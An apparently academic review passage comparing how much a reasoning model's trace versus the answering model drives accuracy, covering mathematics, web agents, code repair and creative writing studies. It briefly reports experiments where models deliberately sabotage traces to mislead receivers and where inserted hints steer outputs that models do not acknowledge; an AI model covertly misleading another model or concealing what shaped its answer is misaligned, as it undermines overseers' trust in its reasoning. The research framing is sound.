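In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took reasoning traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, GPQA and LSAT questions. They gave partial traces to two weak models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, which could add at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Each reasoning model's score was the weak models' average accuracy over all portions of its traces, from the first few sentences to the end.

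More accurate thinkers did not write more useful traces. The correlation between a thinker's accuracy and the usefulness of its traces was −0.39, and controlling for trace length barely changed it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but ranked eleventh in usefulness. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B was right only 58% of the time but ranked second. The claim in the paper's summary that the best-performing models ranked lowest is too strong, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first in usefulness and tied for third in accuracy.

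When Roytburg and colleagues left out every portion of the reasoning that contained the correct answer, the new ranking still correlated with the old one at 0.84 on average, so leaked answers don't explain the ranking. A more likely reason is that strong models skip steps they don't need, and a weak model reading their reasoning can't fill in those steps.

So on problems that all the thinkers can solve, a stronger thinker's reasoning doesn't necessarily help another model more. This suggests that much of the thinker effect in Khalafyan's grid came from larger models solving more questions, although the two experiments used different models. The filter also favours easier problems, because even the weakest of the 12 models had to solve them.

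Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, applied a similar filter and concluded that the receiver of a reasoning trace matters more than the sender. They passed traces from four senders to seven receivers with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using two tests of school arithmetic (GSM8K and SVAMP), one of school science and one of common sense. On questions that all four senders had answered correctly, they measured the share of a receiver's own mistakes that a trace corrected. On GSM8K this share ranged from 49 to 99% depending on the receiver, but only from 67 to 73% depending on the sender.

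The narrow range for senders is partly due to the filter, which removes the main difference between them. The range for receivers is also hard to interpret. Falcon3-10B reached the same conclusion as the sender on 97% of all 1,319 GSM8K questions, which leaves about 40 disagreements. Yet traces corrected only 49% of its mistakes, which leaves about 350 wrong answers on questions that every sender had got right. The two figures can't come from the same prompts. Perhaps the traces in the second test lacked the final line with the answer. If so, the gap between 97% and 49% would show how much of the agreement was copying.

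One receiver's baseline on the science questions is also suspect. Gemma3-12B answered 50 of 757 questions correctly without a reasoning trace, when guessing would have given about 189. With a trace, it corrected 95% of its mistakes, but many of those mistakes were probably failures to answer in the required form.

In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues had each sender rewrite its own correct trace to include one fatal error and no final answer. They gave the rewritten trace to receivers that had answered the question correctly on their own. The receivers switched to a wrong answer in 49% of cases on GSM8K and 40% on SVAMP, compared with 28% on science and 30% on common sense. Since the traces gave no final answer to copy, the reasoning itself must have misled the receivers, and it did so more often in arithmetic.

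The damage on GSM8K varied more with the sender (15 to 77%) than with the receiver (27 to 63%). But senders also differ in how well they follow an instruction to sabotage a trace. Of 925 sample traces on which three annotators agreed, about a quarter were incoherent, not merely wrong.

### Medical examinations and shortened traces

The answerer matters more on questions that depend on specialist knowledge. *CoT-X* used 7,501 five-option questions from Japanese licensing examinations in ten health professions. It tested four Qwen3 models and four DeepSeek models trained to imitate R1. The eight models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each served as both thinker and answerer, which made 64 pairs.

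The answerers saw traces shortened to fit limits of 64 to 1,024 tokens. In one condition, the software kept only the beginning of the trace. In the other, Qwen3-32B divided the trace into segments, scored each for depth, specialist content, connections to other segments and closeness to the conclusion, then summarized the most important ones. At 64 tokens, answerers were right 52% of the time with summaries and 37% with beginnings, and this gap narrowed as the limit rose.

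*CoT-X* takes this as evidence that a summary preserves the reasoning an answerer needs, but leakage of the answer is at least as likely an explanation. A 64-token summary keeps the conclusion and the key evidence, while the first 64 tokens of a long trace seldom contain a conclusion, so the comparison is largely between traces with an answer and traces without one. Qwen3-32B also scores about 80% on this exam by itself, so it may have corrected some traces while summarizing them.

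Larger models were better both at producing reasoning traces (as "thinkers") and at answering from them (as "answerers"). Pairing a 32B thinker with a 7B to 14B answerer kept much of the accuracy of using two 32B models. Models also made better use of traces from their own family. Differences in style may explain this, since pairs from different families gained the most when the trace was rewritten as a summary.

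Between families, DeepSeek traces worked better for Qwen3 answerers than Qwen3 traces did for DeepSeek answerers. *CoT-X* attributes this to compatibility, but the rule for mixed pairs suggests that it reflects the strength of the answerer. Qwen3 was much stronger on this exam. Qwen3-8B beat the 7B DeepSeek model by more than 40 points, and the DeepSeek model scored 23.2% in Japanese, where guessing gives 20%. If the weak thinker with the strong answerer outscores the reverse pair, the answerer effect is larger than the thinker effect, and claim B fails for this change of models.

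That would be a formal task on which the answerer limits performance. The short traces probably contributed, since they leave out facts that the answerer must supply. The result also fits the findings on MMLU-Pro, where the receivers' own knowledge mattered until the trace was almost complete.

### Traces that stop short of the answer

A partial trace can help an answerer that is free to continue, even if it doesn't contain the answer. When Cheng and colleagues let receivers continue reasoning on AIME, most of the first correct answers came before leakage. The receivers could solve some of those problems without help, so Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 cases in which the receiver had failed alone and the trace had not yet stated the answer. A judge model found that 235 of the partial traces mainly suggested an approach and 234 mainly supplied intermediate results. (The remaining 25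 were mixed or unclear, and the researchers agreed with the judge in 42 of 50 cases that they checked.)

One of these traces concerned a game in which players take turns removing one or four tokens. The trace defined a losing position and proposed working out small cases, which was enough for an 8B receiver to finish the problem.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how the chance of success changes over the course of a trace. They define the potential of a partial trace $c_{<t}$ for a question $x$ as the probability that a model that continues from it will reach the right answer $y^*$:

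$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = \Pr\big(y = y^* \mid c_{<t}, x\big)$$

They estimated it by sampling 128 continuations from each point. This resembles Li and colleagues' quality measure, except that the model can keep reasoning before it answers.

The potential often jumped at a single step. A 1989 AIME problem shows why. It asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1, which is tedious to work out by hand unless one knows that

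$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n^2+3n+1)^2$$

With $n = 28$, the answer is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. A model given this identity only has to do simple arithmetic. If most of a problem's difficulty lies in a few steps like finding the identity, a weak model may need only a small part of a strong model's trace.

Bachmann and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B continue reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025. The first 20% of a trace was enough to raise the smaller model's accuracy considerably. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, though less. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters similarly improved when given the beginnings of polished solutions by a 235B model. Some of the improvement may occur because the first fifth of a trace can already contain the answer.

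In other traces, the potential stayed near zero until the end and then rose sharply. Bachmann and colleagues link almost all of these cases to lucky guesses, in which the model's reasoning had not brought it closer to the answer. On AIME 2024, this happened in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces and in none of Qwen3-32B's. A second model given such a trace in full will score well by copying the answer, even though the reasoning is worthless.

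The surest way to exclude leakage is to use traces of different problems. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected traces of about 59,000 problems, mostly mathematical. They used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. For each new problem, the software retrieved three extracts of up to 512 tokens. The test problems came from AIME 2025 and 2026 and were newer than the collection.

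| Accuracy on AIME 2025–2026 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 53.3 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Traces by QwQ-32B | 68.3 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Traces by GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Traces by Gemini 2 in thinking mode | 80.0 | 85.0 | 91.7 |

All three thinkers worked on the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35 points higher with the best traces than with the worst, so the thinker can matter a lot even without answer leakage. For GPT-5 the difference was 5 points, or about three of the 60 problems. Stronger answerers evidently depend less on another model's reasoning when they can do their own.

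Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain may come from finishing within the token limit more often, rather than from solving problems it could not otherwise solve. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited each response to about 16,000 tokens, and in an example they print, all eight of the model's attempts without traces broke off in mid-sentence. Hints that shorten the search for a solution help a model finish before it reaches the limit.

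In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual direction and had small models supply traces to larger ones. The suppliers were ordinary Qwen models, from one with 3 billion parameters to the large Qwen-Max. They wrote short outlines of how to solve a problem, without calculations or a final answer, and could decline if a problem was too hard. Liu and colleagues placed each outline in a reasoning model's thinking block and closed the block. If the supplier declined, the reasoning model worked as usual.

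| Accuracy (%) | Own reasoning | Outline from a 7B model | Outline from Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 95.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 85.6 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 32B imitator of R1, GSM8K | 88.3 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| 32B imitator of R1, MATH-500 | 84.0 | 79.4 | 67.8 |
| 32B imitator of R1, AIME 2024 | 68.9 | 54.3 | 21.1 |

The two reasoning models have the same number of parameters but responded very differently. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, often started reasoning again after the closed block, especially on harder problems. The model trained to imitate R1 almost always answered without further reasoning. On AIME, with outlines from Qwen-Max, its average output fell from 9,915 tokens to 1,482, and its score fell by 48 points.

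An outline was enough for school arithmetic, because the model could do the few remaining steps in its answer, but not for AIME. The AIME result agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that a plan without its execution often brings less than half the benefit.

On the harder tests, the reasoning model scored better with the 7B model as its supplier than with the stronger model, partly because the 7B model supplied fewer outlines. The 7B model declined more of the hard problems, and the reasoning model wrote its own trace for those. The difference in scores therefore overstates any extra harm from the stronger model's outlines.

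## When the answering model still has work to do

A finished trace leaves the answerer little to do except report the result, so a better answerer can add little. In many practical systems, the first model produces less complete work, such as a plan, an outline or several rival solutions. The hypothesis to test is that the answerer effect grows with the amount of work the trace leaves undone.

The 50-step calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the thinker performs $k$ of $n$ steps and the answerer performs the rest, and let $p_t$ and $p_a$ be their chances of getting one step right. Then

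$$S(t,a) = p_t^{\,k}\;p_a^{\,n-k}$$

In the 50-step example, suppose a weak model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and a strong one with probability 0.999. If the thinker performs 40 of the steps, a stronger thinker raises accuracy by 28 percentage points on average, and a stronger answerer raises it by 7. If each performs 25 steps, either upgrade adds 17 points on average. If the thinker performs 10, a stronger answerer adds 28 points and a stronger thinker adds 7.

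Since a short plan may contain the hardest step, "work" has to mean difficulty and not length, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

Most of the studies below call the thinker a planner and the answerer an executor, and their executors usually go on reasoning.

### Planners that spell out each action

*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out tasks on websites. At each turn, a planner looks at a screenshot, updates its plan and names the next step. An actor turns that step into an action such as clicking or typing. A third model, the memory manager, supplies notes from earlier successful tasks.

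On tasks from Amazon, Google Maps and a recipe site, they enlarged one of the three models at a time, using Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and then Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fitted a line to the results:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log(\text{model size}) + \beta$$

The slope $\alpha$ was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave a slope of 15.6. If the logarithm is base 10, as the general level of the scores suggests, using ten times as many parameters adds 16 points for the planner and 12 for the actor.

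The planner has the steeper slope, as the hypothesis predicts when the actor only has to choose one small action. But the actor's slope is three-quarters of the planner's, so the actor matters too. Choosing the right button on a crowded page is evidently still difficult for a small model. In one failure the paper describes, the actor opened the wrong page and the planner then kept repeating the same instruction. The slopes are rough, since each is based on four models and the paper gives no size for Gemini.

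Training produced a clearer difference. Reinforcement learning on the planner alone gave an average success rate of 48% across four sites, compared with 40% for training the actor alone. However, each site had only about 40 tasks, and live websites change. What appears to be the same untrained system scored 35.6% on the recipe site in one comparison and 24.4% in another.

In Dong, Zhang and colleagues' *PEAR* (2025), the planner commits to a plan much earlier. *PEAR* is mainly a security benchmark, but it also measures ordinary performance on 84 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and a program checks each result. The planner may look up data before writing a complete list of software calls with all their arguments. The executor is instructed to make these calls exactly in the given order and report the results.

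For three pairs of models, the published scores cover all four combinations.

| Tasks completed (%) | Weaker model executes | Stronger model executes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano plans | 57.7 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini plans | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash plans | 29.6 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | 40.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 plans | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 plans | 75.0 | 79.0 |

A stronger executor did not make up for a weak planner. With GPT-5 nano planning, the stronger executor did worse than the weaker one, perhaps because it followed bad plans more faithfully. With Gemini 2.0 Flash planning, it scored only 4 points higher.

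A good plan doesn't help much if the executor can't make the calls correctly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the planning, the same upgrade of the executor added 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans led to success in 69% of tasks when Gemini 2.5 Flash carried them out, but in only 49% when Gemini 2.0 Flash did. For the DeepSeek models, the differences are about the size of the margins of error, so only the other two families support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that planner quality matters more.

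### Several solutions to choose from

In *A2R*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) had one model, the explorer, solve a mathematics problem several times. They then gave a second model, the synthesiser, the problem and the short worked solutions, without the long reasoning behind them. The prompt allowed the synthesiser to use these solutions or find a new one.

The solutions state their final answers, so leakage is total. But when they contradict one another, the synthesiser has to work out which, if any, is right. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight solutions per problem and two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

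| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B explorer, 7B synthesiser | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| 7B explorer, 32B synthesiser | 77.9 | 57.5 |
| 32B explorer, 7B synthesiser | 71.3 | 58.3 |
| 32B explorer, 32B synthesiser | 84.2 | 70.8 |

They call the synthesiser "the critical bottleneck". The AIME 2024 results fit that description, since enlarging the synthesiser added 12 points on average and enlarging the explorer added 6. On AIME 2025, enlarging the synthesiser added 14 points and enlarging the explorer added 15. Each contest has 30 problems, so the 7-point gap between the mixed pairs in 2024 amounts to two problems.

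A larger synthesiser seems to help mainly because it solves the problem again. With the 7B explorer, the 32B synthesiser scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, although at least one of the explorer's eight solutions was right on only 75.9% of the problems, so the synthesiser must have found some answers itself. In single unaided attempts, the 32B model beat the 7B model by about 17 points on AIME 2024 and 16 on AIME 2025, slightly more than it did as a synthesiser. Using the 7B synthesiser could be worse than using none. A majority vote among the 32B explorer's solutions scored 79.0% on AIME 2024, and letting the 7B model decide lowered that to 71.3%.

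The best-known result from *A2R* is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. A 4B explorer with four solutions and an 8B synthesiser averaged 68.3% on three sets of competition problems, at 28% lower cost than one attempt by a 32B model, which averaged 67.8%. Training the synthesiser further raised the average to 69.2%. But using the 4B model in both roles already gave 67.8%, so doubling the synthesiser's size added only half a point. Doubling the explorer's size too added 0.9 points. A single attempt by the 4B model scored 60.9%, so most of the improvement came from making four attempts and then reasoning again. The 32B model reached 74.6% with the same procedure.

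Training made more difference than this change in size. Two 8B synthesisers with different training scored 85.2% and 89.6% on AIME 2024 when given solutions from the same explorer.

### Outlines and plans for code

When the second model receives only an outline, it still has to work out almost the whole solution. In Wu, Bai and colleagues' *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026), a planner writes four outlines for a problem in a single response. For the game in which players remove one or four tokens, the planner suggests dynamic programming (building up the answer from smaller cases) in one outline and modular arithmetic in another. The executor, a Qwen3 reasoning model, then writes a separate solution from each outline, using up to 10,000 tokens per solution.

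The table shows how often a single solution was correct on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| Accuracy (%) | 1.7B executor | 4B executor |
|---|---|---|
| No outline | 25.4 | 37.2 |
| 1.7B planner | 25.2 | 36.8 |
| 4B planner | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| 1.7B planner, trained | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| 4B planner, trained | 27.5 | 39.8 |

The larger executor added 6 to 15 points, while the larger planner added almost nothing and lowered the score with the 4B executor. The outlines are mainly meant to make the attempts differ, so Wu, Bai and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 64 solutions was right. With outlines from either trained planner, the 4B executor reached 70.0%, compared with 65.6% without outlines.

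This is the clearest case in favour of the hypothesis. The planner's size did not help, but its quality did matter. Reinforcement learning on the planner raised the 4B executor's accuracy by 5 points with the 1.7B planner and by 8 points with the 4B planner. The planners were base models, which lack the later training that produces a reasoning model, because reasoning models tended to choose one strategy and start solving. A base model that only has to list methods may gain little from more parameters.

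The executors followed the planner's outline in about 70% of cases and sometimes switched methods when the suggested one failed. When they could write 10,000 tokens during the planner's training instead of 4,000, they often recovered from poor outlines. This made the planner look less important and earned it rewards for bad advice, and the finished system scored 7.8 points lower on the 64-solution measure.

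The results are different for software repair plans. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested a 30B coding model on 500 real problems from public software projects, each with a deterministic solution. A planner could explore the project's code, but not change it, before writing a repair plan. The 30B model then had to make the repair itself.

| Source of the plan | Problems solved (%) |
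|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
| The 30B model itself | 48.2 |
| A 480B Qwen model | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 or 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

(Opus has two scores because the researchers tried two settings, one of which let the software use other models for minor subtasks. Sonnet scored the same in both.)

Opus was generally the more capable model, yet Sonnet's plans worked better. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may have assumed more skill than the 30B model had, or that the surrounding software, Claude Code, suits Sonnet. But the gap could be due to chance, since it is only 9 to 18 problems out of 500 and Opus's own score changed by 9 problems between the two settings.

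The larger differences are harder to dismiss. The executor solved almost 10 points more with Sonnet's plan than with its own, even though it still had to write all the code. That seems to contradict the hypothesis, unless most of the difficulty is in finding the cause of the fault, in which case a plan written after exploring the code already contains much of the solution. The experiment can't settle this because it varied the executor's training but not its size. After the 30B model learned from 576 successful repairs by another model, it solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with its own. This training therefore helped about as much as replacing the executor's plan with Sonnet's.

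### Training a model to hand over less

A developer could also let training determine how much the first model passes on. DUET, a method from Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Less is Enough*, does this with two Qwen3 models. The 4B model writes a message $z$, and the 0.6B model answers from the question $x$ and the message. The large model's reward is

$$R(x, y_{\text{with}}) - R(x, y_{\text{alone}}) - \lambda\,\frac{L(z)}{B}$$

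$R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $y_{\text{with}}$ and $y_{\text{alone}}$ are the small model's answers with and without the message, $L(z)$ is the message's length, and $B$ is a target length. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the average message is longer than the target and falls when it is shorter. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the message has the target length. If the message turns a wrong answer into a right one, the reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the small model would have been right anyway, the reward is −0.5. The small model trains at the same time to answer correctly from the messages.

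Subtracting the small model's unaided result affects how training proceeds, but it can't change which message is best for a given question, because that result is the same whatever the large model writes. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell noticeably, and when Chen and colleagues also kept $\lambda$ fixed, the large model ended up writing almost nothing.

| | 4B model alone | Its tokens | DUET | The 4B model's tokens |
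|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89% | 4,358 | 88% | 1,106 |
| AMC 2023 (a mathematics contest) | 90% | 6,948 | 88% | 1,800 |
| AIME 2024 | 66% | 12,458 | 63% | 5,337 |
| GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) | 53% | 6,928 | 48% | 2,402 |

The shorter messages may not leave the small model much more work. Its replies averaged under 1,000 tokens, and a 0.6B model could hardly supply thousands of missing steps on AIME in that space, so most of the deleted text was probably repetition and checking. The reward also doesn't prevent a message from stating the answer.

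Compression worked even when the small model stayed frozen, but training both models gave better accuracy for the same message length, which does fit the hypothesis. An answerer that learns to interpret terse messages lets the thinker write less. The experiments used only one pair of model sizes, so they can't show the effect of changing the size of either the thinker or the answerer.

### How well the hypothesis fits

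The next table lists the average gain, in points, from a better model in each role. The figures for the website tasks are the fitted slopes.

| Study | What the first model hands over | Better first model | Better second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | The next single action | 16 | 12 |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 | A full list of software calls | 18 | −5 |
| Dong and colleagues, Gemini | A full list of software calls | 21 | 14 |
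| Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek | A full list of software calls | 0 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Eight worked solutions | 6 | 12 |
| Wang and colleagues, AIME 2025 | Eight worked solutions | 15 | 14 |
| Wu, Bai and colleagues, untrained planners | A brief outline | −2 | 9 |
| Wu, Bai and colleagues, trained planners | A brief outline | −1 | 13 |

The results generally match the prediction. The first model usually matters more when it specifies every action, the two models matter about equally when the second chooses among solutions, and the second matters more when it starts from an outline. The DeepSeek pair is an exception, but its differences are too small to be strong evidence.

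How much freedom the second model has explains the same trend equally well. *PEAR* tells the executor to follow the plan exactly, so it has little chance to use its own ability. *A2R* invites the synthesiser to find a new solution, and the executors in the outline experiment often departed from the outline. An instruction to follow the plan could limit the effect of the executor's ability on the results even if the plan left much of the work undone. The experiments also differ in their planners, which range from base models to finished reasoning models, and in their tasks, since a website task has little in common with a competition problem.

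The other weakness is that nobody measured how much work was left for the answering model independently of the results. Without such a measure, one can always explain why Sonnet's plans helped by saying they contained the difficult part. Bachmann and colleagues' "potential", the chance that a given model succeeds from a given point, would provide one. None of these six studies ran a proper test, which would use the same models, problems and instructions throughout, vary how much of the solution is handed over, and replace each model in turn.

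Even so, the outline results limit claim B to traces that nearly finish the reasoning. They don't show that reasoning matters less on such tasks, because the executor that improved with size was a reasoning model writing up to 10,000 tokens per solution. Most of the reasoning had moved to the executor.

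## What an open-ended answer owes to the reasoning and to the answering model

An outline for a competition problem leaves most of the work to the answering model, and a better answering model then raises the score more than a better planner does. A reasoning trace for a story or a letter of advice usually leaves even more to do, because little of the final text exists when the trace ends. This makes it plausible that, on open-ended tasks, the thinker effect should be small and the answerer effect larger (claim C).

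Four features of open-ended answers could produce this pattern, and a legal memo is a hard case for all of them. Suppose a tenant asks whether she can leave her flat early. The lease allows this after two years, but a later amendment restarts the two years. Lawyers could organize and word the memo in many good ways, but it gives bad advice if it overlooks the amendment.

### A long answer can do some of its own reasoning

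The Locality theorem of He and colleagues, under which nearly all the sequential work happens in the reasoning trace, applies only to short answers. A model writes an essay over many forward passes, so later sentences can build on earlier ones. A strong answering model could therefore make up for a poor trace by reasoning as it writes.

This is an inference from the theory, and the experimental evidence for it is indirect. According to *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system for writing long stories, planning and memory aids help models whose unaided stories are unstable. But loosely constrained aids can interfere with models that already plan well and keep track of the plot. We would expect this interference if strong models do much of their planning while they write.

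*RAPID* (2025) seems to point the other way, but its test changed two things at once. When this system for writing long articles ran GPT-4o without a writing plan, the articles became less organized and less accurate. That version also wrote all the sections in parallel, so no section could build on another, and they repeated each other's material. Either the missing plan or the parallel writing could explain the decline.

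The order of the text also limits how much a model can reason while writing an answer. Legal memos often open with the conclusion. If the model's first line tells the tenant that she can leave in March, a discussion of the amendment on the second page comes too late to change it. This is like having to answer a mathematics problem before working through it. If the memo ended with its conclusion, the model could work it out while writing. Stories have the same problem when an early scene must prepare for a late one. For example, a mystery writer needs to know the culprit before planting the first clue. Traces should therefore help most with long answers whose opening depends on something the model has yet to work out.

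### Few words of an answer depend on the trace

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find which words in a long answer depend on the reasoning trace. They wanted to train models on tasks that have a good reference answer but no mechanical check, such as revising a paragraph after peer review.

Xu and colleagues sample several reasoning traces for one question. After each trace, a model assigns a probability to every token of the same reference answer. Most tokens get about the same probability whatever the trace contains. Xu and colleagues call the exceptions reasoning-reflective tokens. In their datasets, these tokens made up about 2 to 3% of the reference answers, and often less than 1% in a set of legal contracts.

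In one example, a model had to revise a paper's overview paragraph. In one trace, the model correctly identified that a section had moved, while in another it gave up. Only three tokens of the reference revision varied noticeably between traces: "gives", "existing" and a full stop. A simple average over all tokens ranked the trace in which the model gave up above the useful one.

To correct this, Xu and colleagues give more weight to the tokens that vary. The reward for trace $\hat c_i$ is

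$$r_i = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\text{clip}\big(\pi(y_j \mid q, \hat c_i, y_{<j})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the reference answer, $\pi$ is that token's probability given the question, the trace and the earlier reference tokens, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that probability across traces. The setting $\omega$ controls how much extra weight the reward gives to tokens whose probability varies more across traces. Clipping replaces very low and very high probabilities with fixed limits, because small changes at those extremes are mostly noise.

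In an invented example, a reference answer has 50 tokens, two of which depend on the trace. Each of the two has a probability of 0.8 after a good trace and 0.2 after a bad one. The bad trace suits the style of the reference slightly better, so the other 48 tokens each have a probability of 0.63 after it and 0.60 after the good one. The plain average wrongly ranks the bad trace higher, at 0.613 against 0.608. With $\omega = 2$, the two trace-dependent tokens have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the two traces and a relative weight of $e^{0.6} = 1.82$, compared with 1.03 for the others. The weighted average is 0.614 for the good trace and 0.600 for the bad one.

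Training with this reward improved results on all four tasks. Scores on the first two are win rates against the untrained model.

| | Untrained | Plain average as reward | Weighted reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising scientific paragraphs (win rate) | 50.0 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 63.7 |
| Medical questions (win rate) | 50.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| Contract review (macro-F1) | 68.1 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
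| Financial calculations (accuracy) | 58.1 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 68.4 |

The full method also drops questions on which the traces make little difference and, on most tasks, rejects groups of answers that fail basic yes/no criteria. The weighting helped least on financial calculations, where answers are short and most of their tokens matter. That fits the idea that long answers consist mostly of words the trace does not affect. One network writes both the trace and the answer, and training changes how it does both, so the gains can't be attributed to better reasoning alone.

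A small share of the words can decide the quality of the whole answer. In contract review, the trace affects the fewest words, but the result depends on whether the model assigns the right label, and training raised the score by 16 points. Similarly, the trace may directly affect only a few words in the tenant's memo, but those include the words that tell her whether she can leave.

The method also understates the trace's influence, because the model scores each reference token with all the earlier ones in its context. Once the reference has mentioned the amendment, the sentences that follow are easy to predict whatever the trace contains. But when a model writes the memo itself, the trace can determine whether the memo mentions the amendment.

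*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) demonstrates this kind of control with hints inserted into three models' traces to steer them away from an item that they otherwise mentioned in over 99% of answers. With the hints, two Qwen models mentioned it in fewer than 15% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 26% or 44%, depending on how extreme the hint was. A trace can thus strongly affect what an open-ended answer contains, but whether it affects the answer's quality depends on how much the reader needed the missing item.

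### A different plan need not be a worse one

Two models reasoning about the same story prompt may produce different plots that are equally good. Giving the answering model one plot instead of the other then changes the story but not its score.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues produced short stories in six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each stage. For others, GPT-4 Turbo did every stage, and for the rest, a person took one role. Readers rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7, and software measured how much stories written from the same prompt differed.

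Stories from all-AI chains averaged 5.10 for creativity, as rated by readers, and 0.19 for diversity, while those from all-human chains averaged 4.35 and 0.53. When a person wrote only the plan, diversity rose from the all-AI level of 0.19 to 0.36, and creativity did not differ significantly from that of the all-AI stories. Without a human plan, GPT-4 Turbo tended to repeat itself. For example, two separate chains given a prompt about a conscious AI both told of a researcher who treats the AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

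The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the plans were equally good. Each condition had only 24 chains, and the stories from human plans did not differ significantly from the all-human ones either.

Some plans for fiction seem better than others. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, kept the answering model fixed and changed only the planning model. The models had to write the next chapter of a recent novel from a sketch of the whole story, a summary of earlier chapters, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote a more detailed plan, and an unchanged copy of the same model wrote the chapter.

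To train the planner, Gurung and Lapata rewarded plans that made the author's real chapter easier to predict. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For story information $x$, plan $p$ and real chapter $y$, the improvement is

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, p)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

The trained plans lowered perplexity by only 0.6 to 1.7%, depending on the genre. One would expect a small change if few words depend on the plan. Even so, judges who worked in creative writing usually preferred the chapters written from these plans.

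| Preference for the first option (%) | Trained plan or no plan | Trained or untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 |

The difference between trained and untrained plans is an effect of the thinker, and it may not be small, but it is uncertain because each comparison used only 20 judgments. The overall figure of 64.7% would match 11 of 17 judgments with ties excluded, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in six. The effect was also weaker with models of 3 billion parameters.

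Oddly, compared with no plan, the trained plans improved the language much more than the plot. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used the same reward and found that the traces became repetitive and drifted towards generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. This might explain the difference, since such advice could make the answerer's prose livelier without giving it a better plot.

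The tenant's memo allows much less freedom than a story. Every acceptable plan includes the amendment, so a thinker that misses it makes an error much like a wrong step in a proof.

### Wording, tone and remembered detail

A reasoning trace may specify that a letter should apologize, explain the delay and offer a refund, but it seldom specifies every sentence. The answering model still has to find the right tone and supply details missing from the trace, which depend on its command of language and its knowledge.

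How much this matters depends on what readers value. Suppose a score is a weighted average of the decisions in the trace, $D_t$, and the writing that the answerer adds, $P_a$:

$$S(t,a) = w\,D_t + (1-w)\,P_a$$

If a strong model is 20 points better than a weak one at both thinking and answering, and $w$ is 0.8, as it might be for the legal memo, the thinker effect is 16 points and the answerer effect is 4. For a birthday poem with $w = 0.3$, the effects are 6 and 14 points. The labels "formal" and "open-ended" don't determine $w$. The two contributions are also harder to separate in real answers, because a good sentence may depend on a good idea.

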